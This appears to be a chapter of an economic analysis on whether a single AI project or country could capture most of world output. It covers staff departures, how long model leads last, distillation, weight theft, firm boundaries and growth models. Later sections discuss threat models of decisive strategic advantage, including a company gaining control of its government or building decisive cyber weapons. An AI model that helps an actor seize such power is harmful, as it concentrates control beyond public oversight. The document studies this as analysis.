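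The economist Steven Klepper studied spin-offs, new companies founded by employees of existing ones in the same industry. In his data on American car makers, about 145 of 725 entrants were spin-offs. The most successful companies produced the most spin-offs, and these tended to do better than other new firms. This suggests that founders take something valuable with them from their old employers, although good companies may just attract people who would succeed anywhere.

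Ford made more than half of America's cars in the early 1920s despite spin-offs. William Knudsen, one of its production chiefs, left in 1921 and later ran Chevrolet, which outsold Ford in 1927. Ford was replacing the ageing Model T by then, so Knudsen deserves only part of the credit. Even so, Ford stayed far ahead for years in a state that refused to enforce non-compete agreements, which bar employees from working for a rival for some time after they leave.

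California has refused to enforce most such agreements since 1872. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson (1999) argued that this helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook the technology industry around Boston, where courts did enforce them. According to Saxenian, Silicon Valley added about 150,000 technology jobs between 1975 and 1990, three times as many as the Boston area. This comparison can't establish the cause, though, because the two regions differed in many other ways.

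Michigan provides a better test because it began allowing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it rewrote its antitrust law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) tracked inventors' job changes through patents and found that mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to other states that did not enforce non-competes. If 10% of inventors had been changing employers each year, about 9.2% would have done so after the change. The effect was roughly twice as large for specialists, who are probably more like AI researchers. Non-compete law therefore affects how often people move, but other factors evidently matter more.

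### Companies founded by departing AI researchers

Anthropic is the most successful company started by departing staff. Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020 after disagreements about the risks of AI, according to Mint's *Who are Anthropic’s seven founders who became multibillionaires*. In February 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic appeared to have more revenue than OpenAI.

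Most of the others have done much worse. The table includes companies absorbed by larger ones. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* supplies most of the figures for companies founded since 2024.

| Company | Founded | Where its founders came from | Capital | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | about $7bn promised by early 2024 | reached first place after just over three years |
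| Character.AI | 2021 | Google | about $0.2bn | Google rehired the founders in 2024 |
| Adept | 2022 | Google, OpenAI | about $0.4bn | Amazon hired the founders in 2024 |
| Inflection | 2022 | mainly DeepMind | about $1.5bn | Microsoft hired most of the staff in 2024 |
| Mistral | 2023 | Meta, DeepMind | about $3bn by 2025 | sells models, has never led |
| xAI | 2023 | several developers | over $20bn by mid-2025, with debt | close to the leaders after 28 months, had not led by June 2026 |
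| Reflection AI | 2024 | DeepMind | $4.6bn | first open model far below the top five |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | mainly OpenAI | $8bn | no public model |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | mainly OpenAI | over $2bn | first model ranked thirteenth |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | 2025 | Meta | $1bn | no frontier model |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2025 | DeepMind | $1.1bn | no frontier model |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Google | $1.2bn | early results shared with a few companies |

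Only one of the twelve has taken first place, but half of them are less than three years old, and Anthropic itself took longer than that to get there. FutureSearch's median forecasts for a first frontier model run from April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence to June 2039 for AMI Labs, which the AI pioneer Yann LeCun founded to pursue alternatives to language models. The ranges are very wide (November 2027 to July 2039 for Safe Superintelligence), so we can conclude little from these forecasts except that quick success is unlikely.

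The main obstacle for departing staff who start a rival is probably money for chips. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new laboratories in two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. That money would have lasted about seven months at the rate Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic got this far with the help of large companies, and Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia among its investors. A start-up whose founders had similar knowledge but no such backer would lack the money to use it.

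New companies can also lose key staff. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost one co-founder to Meta in October 2025. Two more returned to OpenAI in January 2026 (Low, 2026), and Fortune reported that at least two other researchers were leaving the same week. Established developers can recover talent this way, sometimes at great expense. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the deal that brought back Character.AI's founders.

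The newest companies show that departures have not slowed. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three other senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop. *Jeff Dean's AI startup raises $1.2 billion* (UA.News) lists Google's parent company, Alphabet, among the investors, so Google has kept a stake in their work. Mirendil's two founders had left Anthropic after barely a year, according to Dina (2026) in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*.

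### Hiring without starting a company

Meta's 2025 recruitment drive is a better test of what talent can do when chips are plentiful. Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new superintelligence group. It recruited dozens of researchers, many from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Headlines collected in Gwern's *‘AI economics’ directory* mention pay packages of $250 million and an OpenAI memo comparing the recruitment to a burglary.

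Meta released the group's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a little over nine months after announcing the group. It scored 154.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier and three points below the leader. A year before, Meta's Llama 4 Scout had been some 14 points behind the best model of its day. (Scout was not Meta's largest model, so the comparison flatters the improvement.)

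This is decent evidence that a company with enough chips can buy its way from far behind to a few months behind in under a year. It doesn't show that the recruits' knowledge of their old employers' secrets caused the improvement, because Meta also spent heavily on computing power over the same period, and talented people would have helped even if they had brought no secrets.

### How long leads last

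GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, and no model since has led for 100 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 |
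| o3-pro | June 2025 | 58 |

Seven weeks is a poor estimate of how long a company stays ahead, because the model that overtakes a company's leading model is often its own. OpenAI's o1, for example, replaced OpenAI's o1-mini. Between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI held first place in Epoch AI's scores for all but about six weeks, when Google held it. Some of these leads were too small to mean much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161.0, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.3 seven weeks earlier. A company can therefore stay in first place for a long time with a frontier lead of only a few weeks.

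Anyone can download open-weight models, so their lag behind the best closed models shows how far behind a company would be if it did no training of its own. According to Epoch AI, that lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is clearly better. The lag is six months if the open model must score higher.

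The average gap in scores was eight points, or about seven months of progress, since Epoch AI finds that the best score rises by about 14 points a year. The estimates also differ because some measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, while others measure how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 makes this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A follower that improves at half the leader's pace would need 14 months to gain eight points.

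Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests, which developers can't practise on, as on public ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so the true frontier lead could be longer than any of these figures.

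### Separating departures from other leaks

Rivals can catch up without hiring anyone. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used the design in its first GPT model a year later. Sometimes a rival only needs to know that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI announced o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several other companies had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI also mentions a rumour that Anthropic needed about two weeks.

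People now often use "distillation" loosely to mean training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude, and one of them, MiniMax, allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to extract its methods. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power needed severalfold but doubts it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in chips. A developer can stop it by not selling access to its best model.

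Theft can happen whether or not anyone leaves. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Model weights are also compact enough to steal. The weights of Meta's Llama model leaked onto the internet in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

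Comparing Chinese and American developers gives a rough estimate of the effect of staff movement, since Fortune notes that Chinese developers don't compete for the same talent pool as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The leading American companies, which constantly hire from one another, are often within weeks or a few months of each other. If staff movement explained the whole difference, it would shorten leads by perhaps five months.

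The true effect is probably smaller, since Chinese developers also have far fewer chips, but heavy distillation may have kept them closer than they would otherwise be. The comparison can't give an exact figure, but it suggests that keeping its staff would not put a leader years ahead.

### Why staff leave and how companies keep them

Klepper attributed spin-offs to disagreement. An employee who thinks his company is making a mistake, and cannot persuade it to change course, may start his own. Shockley's staff and Anthropic's founders both fit this account. Disputes about safety may become more common as a project approaches dominance, because its staff would have more reason to worry about what it might do.

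People who leave over safety do not always help a competitor. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in 2024, publicly criticized the company's priorities, and took his experience to Anthropic, a rival. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026 and, according to Singh, called for more coordination between companies and governments. His public warning could lead to regulation that slows every developer.

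Money also draws people away, and companies respond with higher pay and shares that employees receive only if they stay. These incentives work less well once employees are rich. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, each founder's stake was worth an estimated $18 billion, and employees with much smaller stakes may also be able to afford to leave. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure is equivalent to losing about 18% of recruits each year, though not all of those who left would have joined rivals or known important secrets.

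California's AI companies can't rely on non-competes. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly used them to keep some researchers away from competitors for up to a year on full pay. A year's delay could be valuable even if everyone eventually moved, since the frontier advances about 14 index points in a year. A government project could go further by classifying the work and prosecuting people who disclosed it, although Klaus Fuchs passed on the design of the plutonium bomb despite similar precautions.

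### If AI does the research

A project that automated its research could tell fewer people how its models work. Suppose each person who knows an important secret has a 10% chance of taking it to a rival in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.9^*n*, where *n* is the number who know.

| People who know the secret | Chance it stays inside for a year |
|---|---|
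| 3 | 73% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

Large research staffs therefore make secrets very hard to keep. AI researchers could remove much of this problem, because they would not receive job offers from rivals such as Meta. But if only a few people know a project's secrets, rivals and spies have a short list of targets, and there are fewer colleagues who might notice one of those people behaving oddly.

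Closing one channel may still lengthen the lead only modestly. In the earlier example, a rival that benefits from 12 leaks a year stays about 1.3 months behind. If four of those leaks come from departures and the project stops them, the gap grows to 1.9 months. To get a much longer lead, the project would also have to prevent distillation and reveal little about what its models can do. It could hardly do either while selling them to the public. Such secrecy would be very expensive for a project seeking a majority of world output, but one seeking a decisive strategic advantage might accept the cost.

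Stolen weights would become more valuable if the model could do AI research. At present a thief gets a product that will soon be out of date. The thief would then also get the equivalent of a research staff, including much of the judgement that a lab now loses only when people leave. The thief would still need chips to run the model. A tenth of the leader's chips would run a tenth as many copies, which at λ = 0.5, the parallelisation penalty used earlier as an example, would make about a third as much progress. The leader would immediately start to pull away again unless the thief could keep stealing.

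If automation made the leader's research ten times as fast, the leader would make two and a half years' worth of progress, at today's pace, during a rival's three-month training run. Departures look like a much weaker check on such a project than they have been on OpenAI.

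## Comparing internal costs with the cost of cooperation among rivals

Even if a leading project keeps its staff and its secrets, AI could make it easier for its rivals to work together. The agents that help a large project run its divisions could also help separate companies find partners, agree on terms and check that everyone keeps to them. As Coase noted, whether firms grow or shrink depends on whether the costs of organizing work inside a firm fall more than the costs of dealing with other firms.

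### What happens when both costs fall

Suppose the economy has 1,000 industries and a project is deciding how many to run itself. Arranging for outsiders to handle an industry costs $100 million a year. Arranging the *n*th industry inside costs $20 million plus $0.2 million × *n*. By the rule used for the furniture maker, the project runs (100 − 20)/0.2 = 400 industries itself.

| Change | Starting cost inside | Rise per industry | Cost outside | Industries inside |
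|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | $0.2m | $100m | 400 |
| All costs fall 90% | $2m | $0.02m | $10m | 400 |
| Inside 90%, outside 80% | $2m | $0.02m | $20m | 900 |
| Inside 90%, outside 97% | $2m | $0.02m | $3m | 50 |
| All fall 90%, except that the rise falls 99% | $2m | $0.002m | $10m | all 1,000 |

Inside costs fall by at least 90% in every row after the first, but the number of industries the project runs ranges from 50 to all of them. The last row, where the rise in cost per industry falls faster than anything else, is closest to what Wei Dai expects. Cheaper contracts could still stop such a project short of 1,000 industries, but only if the outside cost fell by more than 96%, to below $4 million.

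If all costs fall by the same proportion, the boundary stays where it was, but departing from it costs less. At the original costs, running all 1,000 industries costs $36 billion a year more than stopping at 400. After a 90% fall in every cost, the difference is $3.6 billion. A project that wanted control for its own sake could more easily afford this, as could rivals that wanted a somewhat inefficient alliance.

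### The case for smaller units

Much of the cost of using a market is people's time. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once and bargain for longer than a person would, because running it costs little. For example, it might start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

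Making deals cheaper to negotiate has side effects, though. If applicants can send every employer a tailored letter for almost nothing, employers get too many letters and find it harder to pick the right person. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. The overall cost of dealing with outsiders could therefore fall by much less than the cost of negotiating one deal. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, write mainly about consumers. They expect big changes in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but they don't predict that firms in general will shrink.

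Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, do make that prediction for fields where knowledge changes quickly. They disclose a commercial interest in it as the founders of Mantix, which builds infrastructure for this way of doing business.

The model's result depends on whether coordination costs grow with the number of connections between suppliers or with the number of tasks. If every supplier's software has to work with every other's, each new supplier adds a connection to every existing one. Under a shared standard, each supplier needs only one connection, to the standard itself.

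The main remaining cost is checking the work. Leaving out two constants, the model puts the cost of checking a task that involves *k* suppliers at

*k*^γ + *qk*².

The first term is the cost of checking each supplier separately, and γ is below 1 if the same tests work for many suppliers. The second is the cost of checking that the suppliers' work fits together, where *q* is the fraction of suppliers for whom this matters. Suppose γ is 0.5. Going from 10 suppliers to 40 then raises the total cost from 3.2 to 6.3 if none of their work has to fit together, and from 103 to 1,606 if all of it does. Buying translations from 40 firms is like the first case, and designing an aircraft with 40 firms is like the second.

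Klein and Wieczorek assume that γ is below 1, and they have not tested their prediction against data on firm sizes. A bigger problem is that the formula does not depend on who owns the suppliers. One company could connect its own divisions through the same standard and reuse the same tests.

They acknowledge that AI lowers internal costs too, but argue separately that outside costs will matter more. Knowledge in law, medicine and software goes out of date quickly. An outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients, while an integrated company has to bear it alone in every field. They expect larger firms in logistics and manufacturing, where knowledge is more stable. The argument about specialists is reasonable for a company that adapts somebody else's model, but much less convincing for the developer of the best model, which can improve its performance in many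 fields at once and sell it to the specialist's clients.

Klein and Wieczorek also expect a few enormous companies to pass work to these specialists, and they warn that such a company could become a gatekeeper if it controlled identity checks, prices or the choice of supplier. Its value added might be modest, because it would buy most of what it sold, but it could still hold a great deal of power in an economy of tiny producers by deciding who got to do business.

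### The case for larger units

Some things are hard to buy even if contracts become very cheap. A drug company that wants outside help with its research may have to reveal what it is working on. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, suggest that if every company can use equally good AI, a company's internal data may set it apart, which would be a reason not to share it. They also point out that a model's know-how is in its weights, so copying the weights transfers the know-how without anyone having to explain it. A project can copy weights freely between its own divisions, but it would lose control of them if it gave them to a customer.

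The chapter mostly poses research questions rather than reporting findings. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when it was published. One of the questions raises the opposite possibility. If AI could work out any competitor's secrets, a company would give up little secrecy by outsourcing, so it would lose an old reason to keep work in-house.

Small firms that rent a model also depend on its developer. Windsurf, which makes AI programming tools, said in June 2025 that Anthropic had cut off most of its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time. A longer contract might have helped, but a developer far enough ahead might prefer to break it and pay damages. Chatterji and colleagues add that a few companies controlling the best AI can raise costs for every firm that uses it.

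Contracts are also a weak substitute for trust when the stakes are high. Klein and Wieczorek count the cost of using an agent as its computing cost plus the expected damage from its mistakes. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one deal out of 10,000, the expected loss is 10 cents on a $1,000 order and $1 million on a $10 billion chip purchase. Cheaper computing doesn't reduce that loss. Mistakes inside a project cost money too, but in a deal with an outside partner, the partner may profit from the mistakes and so have a reason to encourage them. And if a partner leaks a secret algorithm, a court can award damages but can't make the algorithm secret again.

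### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI may be one. Training a model is expensive, but answering a question is cheap. A company with more users also gets more data, which it can use to improve its model and attract still more users.

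Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it and $13 billion in annual revenue. These figures technically fit the definition of a natural monopoly, since one company could serve the customers for $6 billion and two would need $7 billion. But the revenue would easily cover the duplicated training. The figures also leave out most research. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and a competitor that had to repeat much of that work would need far more than $1 billion.

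Their stronger argument is about companies that follow close behind the leader. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, matching GPT-4, which cost $100 million to train, would cost $12.5 million two years later. Less than two years after GPT-4 came out, DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a better model, although this figure excludes the research behind it. A leader can therefore charge monopoly prices only for what its newest models can do, and only for a short time.

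Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data still matters much, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. They sketch a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue but profit margins of only 1%. Each company's revenue would be about 1.5% of world output, more than twice Amazon's share today but far from a majority.

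This is a good case against a lasting monopoly on selling AI models. It applies less to a developer that also owns the chips and data centres, because Goldstein and Salib deliberately set such combinations aside. They also treat a six-month lag as short, which it is for a customer waiting for a cheaper chatbot, but it would be very long for a rival if the leading project's AI had made that project's research ten times as fast.

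### What recent data show

So far, the statistics are little help in choosing between these cases. Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?* cites Stripe Economics to show that businesses without employees have grown since 2008, both in number and as a share of new businesses. The internet, tax changes and easier access to health insurance explain part of this rise, which began long before today's AI. A change in how statisticians count may also explain part of it. Asia Times, which republished the article, explains that a solo business counted as an employer once its income passed a threshold, and a reader of the original links a jump in 2022 to a change in that rule.

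Applications to start a business in the United States rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.4 million in 2021, according to the Census Bureau. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so it can't have caused that increase.

The internet may be the best precedent for AI's effect on outsourcing. A commenter on Noahpinion, who writes as one of the researchers, describes a 2025 paper by Forman and McElheran that used census data on American manufacturers. When these firms adopted the internet, they transferred meaningfully fewer goods within their own companies, especially if they already supplied both themselves and outside customers. AI may not have the same effect. Another commenter expects companies to bring call centres back in-house, because AI removes the trouble of hiring and managing staff, but expects law firms to send more routine work to specialists. If both happened, the average level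 of outsourcing across industries might barely change.

Staff numbers will become a worse measure of size as agents do more of the work. Klein and Wieczorek mention Midjourney, an image-generation company with an estimated $200 million in revenue and fewer than 40 employees. A project could produce most of world output with a few thousand employees and still count as a medium-sized company in employment statistics.

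### Whether rivals could pool their resources

Suppose the leader has 40% of the world's AI chips and three rivals have 20% each. Suppose also that output is proportional to the computing power used for training multiplied by the computing power used to run copies, as in Epoch AI's formula with *c* = 1.

| Arrangement | Output |
|---|---|
| Leader alone | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| One rival alone | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
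| Three rivals together | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| Three rivals together, losing a third of their training power | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

The alliance would produce more than the leader unless cooperation wasted over 56% of its output (46% if *c* is 0.5). The last row uses the pessimistic estimate of what a developer loses by training one model across eight sites, and the alliance is still well ahead.

Keeping the alliance together would be harder. If the three rivals share the output equally, each gets 0.12. The leader could instead invite one of them to join it. The pair would produce 0.36, so the leader could give its new partner up to 0.20 without being worse off. If all three members demanded 0.20 to stay, the alliance would need 0.60, but it has only 0.36. It would therefore need an agreement that members could not easily leave, or a competition authority that let the rivals cooperate but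 stopped the leader from buying them one at a time.

Sematech illustrates the difficulty of cooperation among rivals. Fourteen American chip makers founded it in 1987 to catch up with Japanese competitors, and the government provided about $100 million a year. The members were reluctant to share their manufacturing secrets, so Sematech concentrated on improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. American chip makers recovered in the following years, but economists disagree about how much Sematech contributed.

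European aircraft makers formed Airbus in 1970 to compete with Boeing and other American manufacturers. Each partner was both an owner and a supplier, so it could gain by overcharging for the parts it made, and the partners hid their true costs from one another. They did not merge most of the business into a single company until 2001. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, after a lot of government support.

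AI could make such an alliance cheaper to run. An agent could inspect every partner's accounts and data centres and report only whether each partner had kept its promises, so the partners would not have to reveal their secrets to one another. But they would have to trust the agent. If the leader had by far the best model, they might have to choose between renting an inspector from the leader and using a worse one.

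Better algorithms could also let the leader offset the alliance's extra chips. In the example, the alliance produces 2.25 times as much as the leader, so the leader would match it if its training algorithms were 2.25 times as efficient. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the leader would need to be about five months ahead. If research were going ten times as fast, it would need to be only 16 days ahead, and rivals could hardly negotiate an alliance in that time, even with AI agents drafting the contracts.

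## Combining the estimates in a worked calculation

How far a project gets depends on how fast it grows compared with everyone else, how much its size slows it down, and how long its advantage lasts. A simple model can combine these three things, but only as an illustration, because nobody has measured them well enough to make a forecast. Let *s* be the project's share of world output, *a* its yearly growth advantage over the rest of the world while it is small, and *b* the rate at which size erodes that advantage. Then

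d*s*/d*t* = *s*(1 − *s*)(*a* − *bs*).

The last bracket is the project's advantage at its current size. The factors *s* and 1 − *s* make the share change slowly when the project has little to grow from or little left to gain. The equation is easier to follow through the ratio of the project's output to everyone else's, which grows at a rate of *a* − *bs*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the ratio multiplies by about 2.7 every year. (These letters have different meanings from those in the furniture maker's costs.)

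### Costs that rise with size

If *b* is greater than *a*, the share stops growing at *a*/*b*, where the advantage reaches zero. Rising costs therefore keep the project below half of world output only if *b* is more than 2*a*. The table shows a project that starts at 0.1% of world output with *a* = 1.

| *b* | Where the share stops | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.9 years |
| 1 | 100% | 7.9 years |
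| 1.5 | 67% | 9.0 years |
| 2 | 50% | never quite |
| 4 | 25% | never |

Costs below the threshold delay the project surprisingly little. With *b* at 1.5, it reaches half only about two years later than it would without these costs, even though it has lost three-quarters of its advantage by then. The delay is short because the project is small for most of the time before that point, and the costs hardly matter while it is small.

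Williamson's model of control loss gives a rough idea of how large *b* might be. Growing from 0.1% to 50% takes about nine doublings, which would reduce the project's effectiveness by 29% at α = 0.9 and by 3% at α = 0.99. If a small project grows at a continuous rate of 1.5 a year and the rest of the world at 0.5, *a* is 1. If the project's growth then falls in proportion to its effectiveness, at α = 0.9 it would still be growing at about 1.07 a year when it reached 50%. That makes *b* about 0.86, far below the 2 needed to stop it.

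If the rest of the world grew at 1.2 instead, *a* would be 0.3, and the same inefficiency would stop the project at 35%. So a forecaster cannot judge the effect of internal costs without knowing how fast the rivals grow. Modest diseconomies of scale can keep the project from reaching a majority if its rivals grow nearly as fast, but not if they grow far more slowly. This calculation adapts Williamson's model loosely, because his losses come with each doubling and nearly two-thirds of them would occur before the project reached 5%.

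### An advantage that leaks away

Now suppose the project has no diseconomies of scale, but its advantage fades as rivals catch up. For the project to grow from 0.1% of total output to half, the ratio of its output to everyone else's has to rise 999-fold, which takes a cumulative advantage of ln 999, or 6.9. An advantage that starts at 1 and halves every year adds up to 1/ln 2, or 1.44, over unlimited time, so the project's share levels off near 0.42%. To reach half, it would need an initial advantage of about 4.8.

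| Time for the advantage to halve | Final share if *a* starts at 1 | Initial *a* needed to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.21% | 9.6 |
| 1 year | 0.42% | 4.8 |
| 2 years | 1.8% | 2.4 |
| 5 years | 58% | 0.96 |

The initial advantage multiplied by its half-life in years must be at least 4.8. A perfectly coordinated project can therefore stay tiny if others copy it quickly. If AI research sped up further research and the advantage doubled each year instead of halving, a project starting at *a* = 1 would reach half in two and a half years.

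A state starts much closer to half than a company does. The same fading advantage that takes a company from 0.1% to 0.42% would take the United States from 26% to 60%. But nearly tripling in a year relative to everyone else is far harder for a whole economy than for a software company.

### How well the evidence fixes the numbers

The starting share is the best known of these quantities. Anthropic's is about 0.02%, so it would need a cumulative advantage of about 8.3.

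The growth advantage is much less certain. Anthropic's revenue growth in the second and third quarters of 2026 corresponds to yearly rates of 3.6 and 1.5. The estimates below assume that value added grows at the same rate as revenue. If the advantage stayed at 1.5, Anthropic would produce half of world output in about five and a half years. If the advantage halved every year, Anthropic's share would level off near 0.2%. If it kept falling as fast as it did between those two quarters, the share would level off near 0.04%. The estimates differ only because they assume different rates of decline, and two quarters of data are too few to determine which rate is right.

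The short leads of individual models suggest a half-life of months, but a company that keeps releasing better models could have a longer one. The quantities also affect one another, since secrecy slows copying but would also reduce a project's revenue and so lower *a*.

As for *b*, nobody has measured α in a large firm, and the experiments on AI teams are consistent with anything from a trivial coordination burden to a crippling one. Epoch AI's formula for training and running models even suggests that *b* could be negative over some range, in which case size would add to the advantage.

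### Winning without a large share of output

The company that stalled at 0.42% of world output would have value added of about $500 billion a year, twice the annual budget of Berg and Ho's national project. Much of that would go to wages and taxes, but the company could still afford a very large effort to develop one decisive capability. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, by the blogger thezvi, distinguishes economic from military competition and lists drone swarms and decisive cyber weapons among the ways AI could bring military dominance.

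An inefficient organisation can win a race for such a capability. Suppose a company would need five years to develop a decisive cyber weapon. A government project has three times the company's resources but wastes half of them, leaving it with 1.5 times the company's effective effort. With a parallelisation penalty of λ = 0.5, it progresses 1.22 times as fast and finishes in 4.1 years, 11 months ahead of the company. Its total spending is about two and a half times the company's.

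Governments have accepted this kind of waste before, as Groves's budget shows, and they may have stronger reasons to accept it with AI. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes a world in which countries that hold back could face rivals with economies 10, 100 and eventually 1,000 times as large as their own. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes what he considers a tail risk, in which governments afraid of falling behind give AI companies special legal treatment and the companies use it to absorb industries such as energy and logistics. He notes that this depends on how easily others can catch up with the best models.

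### Kokotajlo's argument about short leads

Whether 11 months is long enough to matter depends on how fast technology is changing. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, considered a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing together. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project would still gain a decisive strategic advantage:

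1. Several times in the past 300 years, the leading nation could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is worth as much as those 30 years.
3. A project can build such a lead without out-inventing the rest of the world. It uses everyone's published ideas and keeps its own secret.
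4. Leaks and spying depend on people, so they would not speed up tenfold. Investors or a government could support the project while it sold little.

Rivals could share their research to catch up, but Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a single project.

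In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later explained that he had made a serious mistake by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 30 secret ideas and its rivals gain 10 new ones a year, so it is three years ahead. If its rivals start gaining 100 a year, the same 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead. When most progress comes from public discoveries, keeping a three-year lead through the acceleration is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been during the twentieth century.

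The correction also limits an earlier calculation, in which a steady lead of 4.5 months eventually amounted to ten doublings in algorithmic efficiency. The lead stays at 4.5 months if each project relies on its own secret ideas, but it shrinks if the acceleration comes mostly from ideas both can use.

Kokotajlo still thought a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of an acceleration lasting several years. He quotes Paul Christiano, who agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others technologically and win a war, but did not think the same of a company. Kokotajlo answers that a company need not fight its government if it can gain control of it, for instance through lobbying and activism. That route would require a very small share of world output, but it is also the hardest to model.

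### Davidson's argument about one country

Tom Davidson (a different Davidson from the one who wrote about central planning) asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a country could gain a decisive advantage by growth alone. He expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all work, because an economy could then turn its output into more workers. In his simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

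*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is its initial output and *k* is a constant. If an economy of 60 units grows at 6%, one of 40 units grows at 4%, and the gap keeps widening.

Trade makes this harder because, if all the other countries trade with one another, they grow as one large economy. The leader then outgrows them only if it starts with more than half of world output. In the share model, its advantage becomes proportional to 2*s* − 1, which is negative when its share *s* is below half.

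Davidson thinks AI could lift the United States above half of world output. He says Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The comparison looks generous because, on Maddison's estimates, Britain's share rose eightfold only if the count starts around 1500. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose only as much as Britain's did between 1820 and 1870, the American share would reach about 40%. Davidson also notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc could start above the threshold.

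No country makes everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. Davidson thinks a leader might accept this for a short time or separate from the others gradually. Members of a bloc of 51 out of 100 equal partners might also fear that, once they had outgrown the other 49, a group of 26 would do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks that a shared ideology could prevent this, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

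Davidson takes the objection about copying most seriously. Most factories and workers are outside the leading country, so its AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign factories expand, for example by helping German factories build new robots in Germany. Blocking such deals would take a large government effort against the interests of the country's own companies. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest if it made that effort, but he is unsure whether any would.

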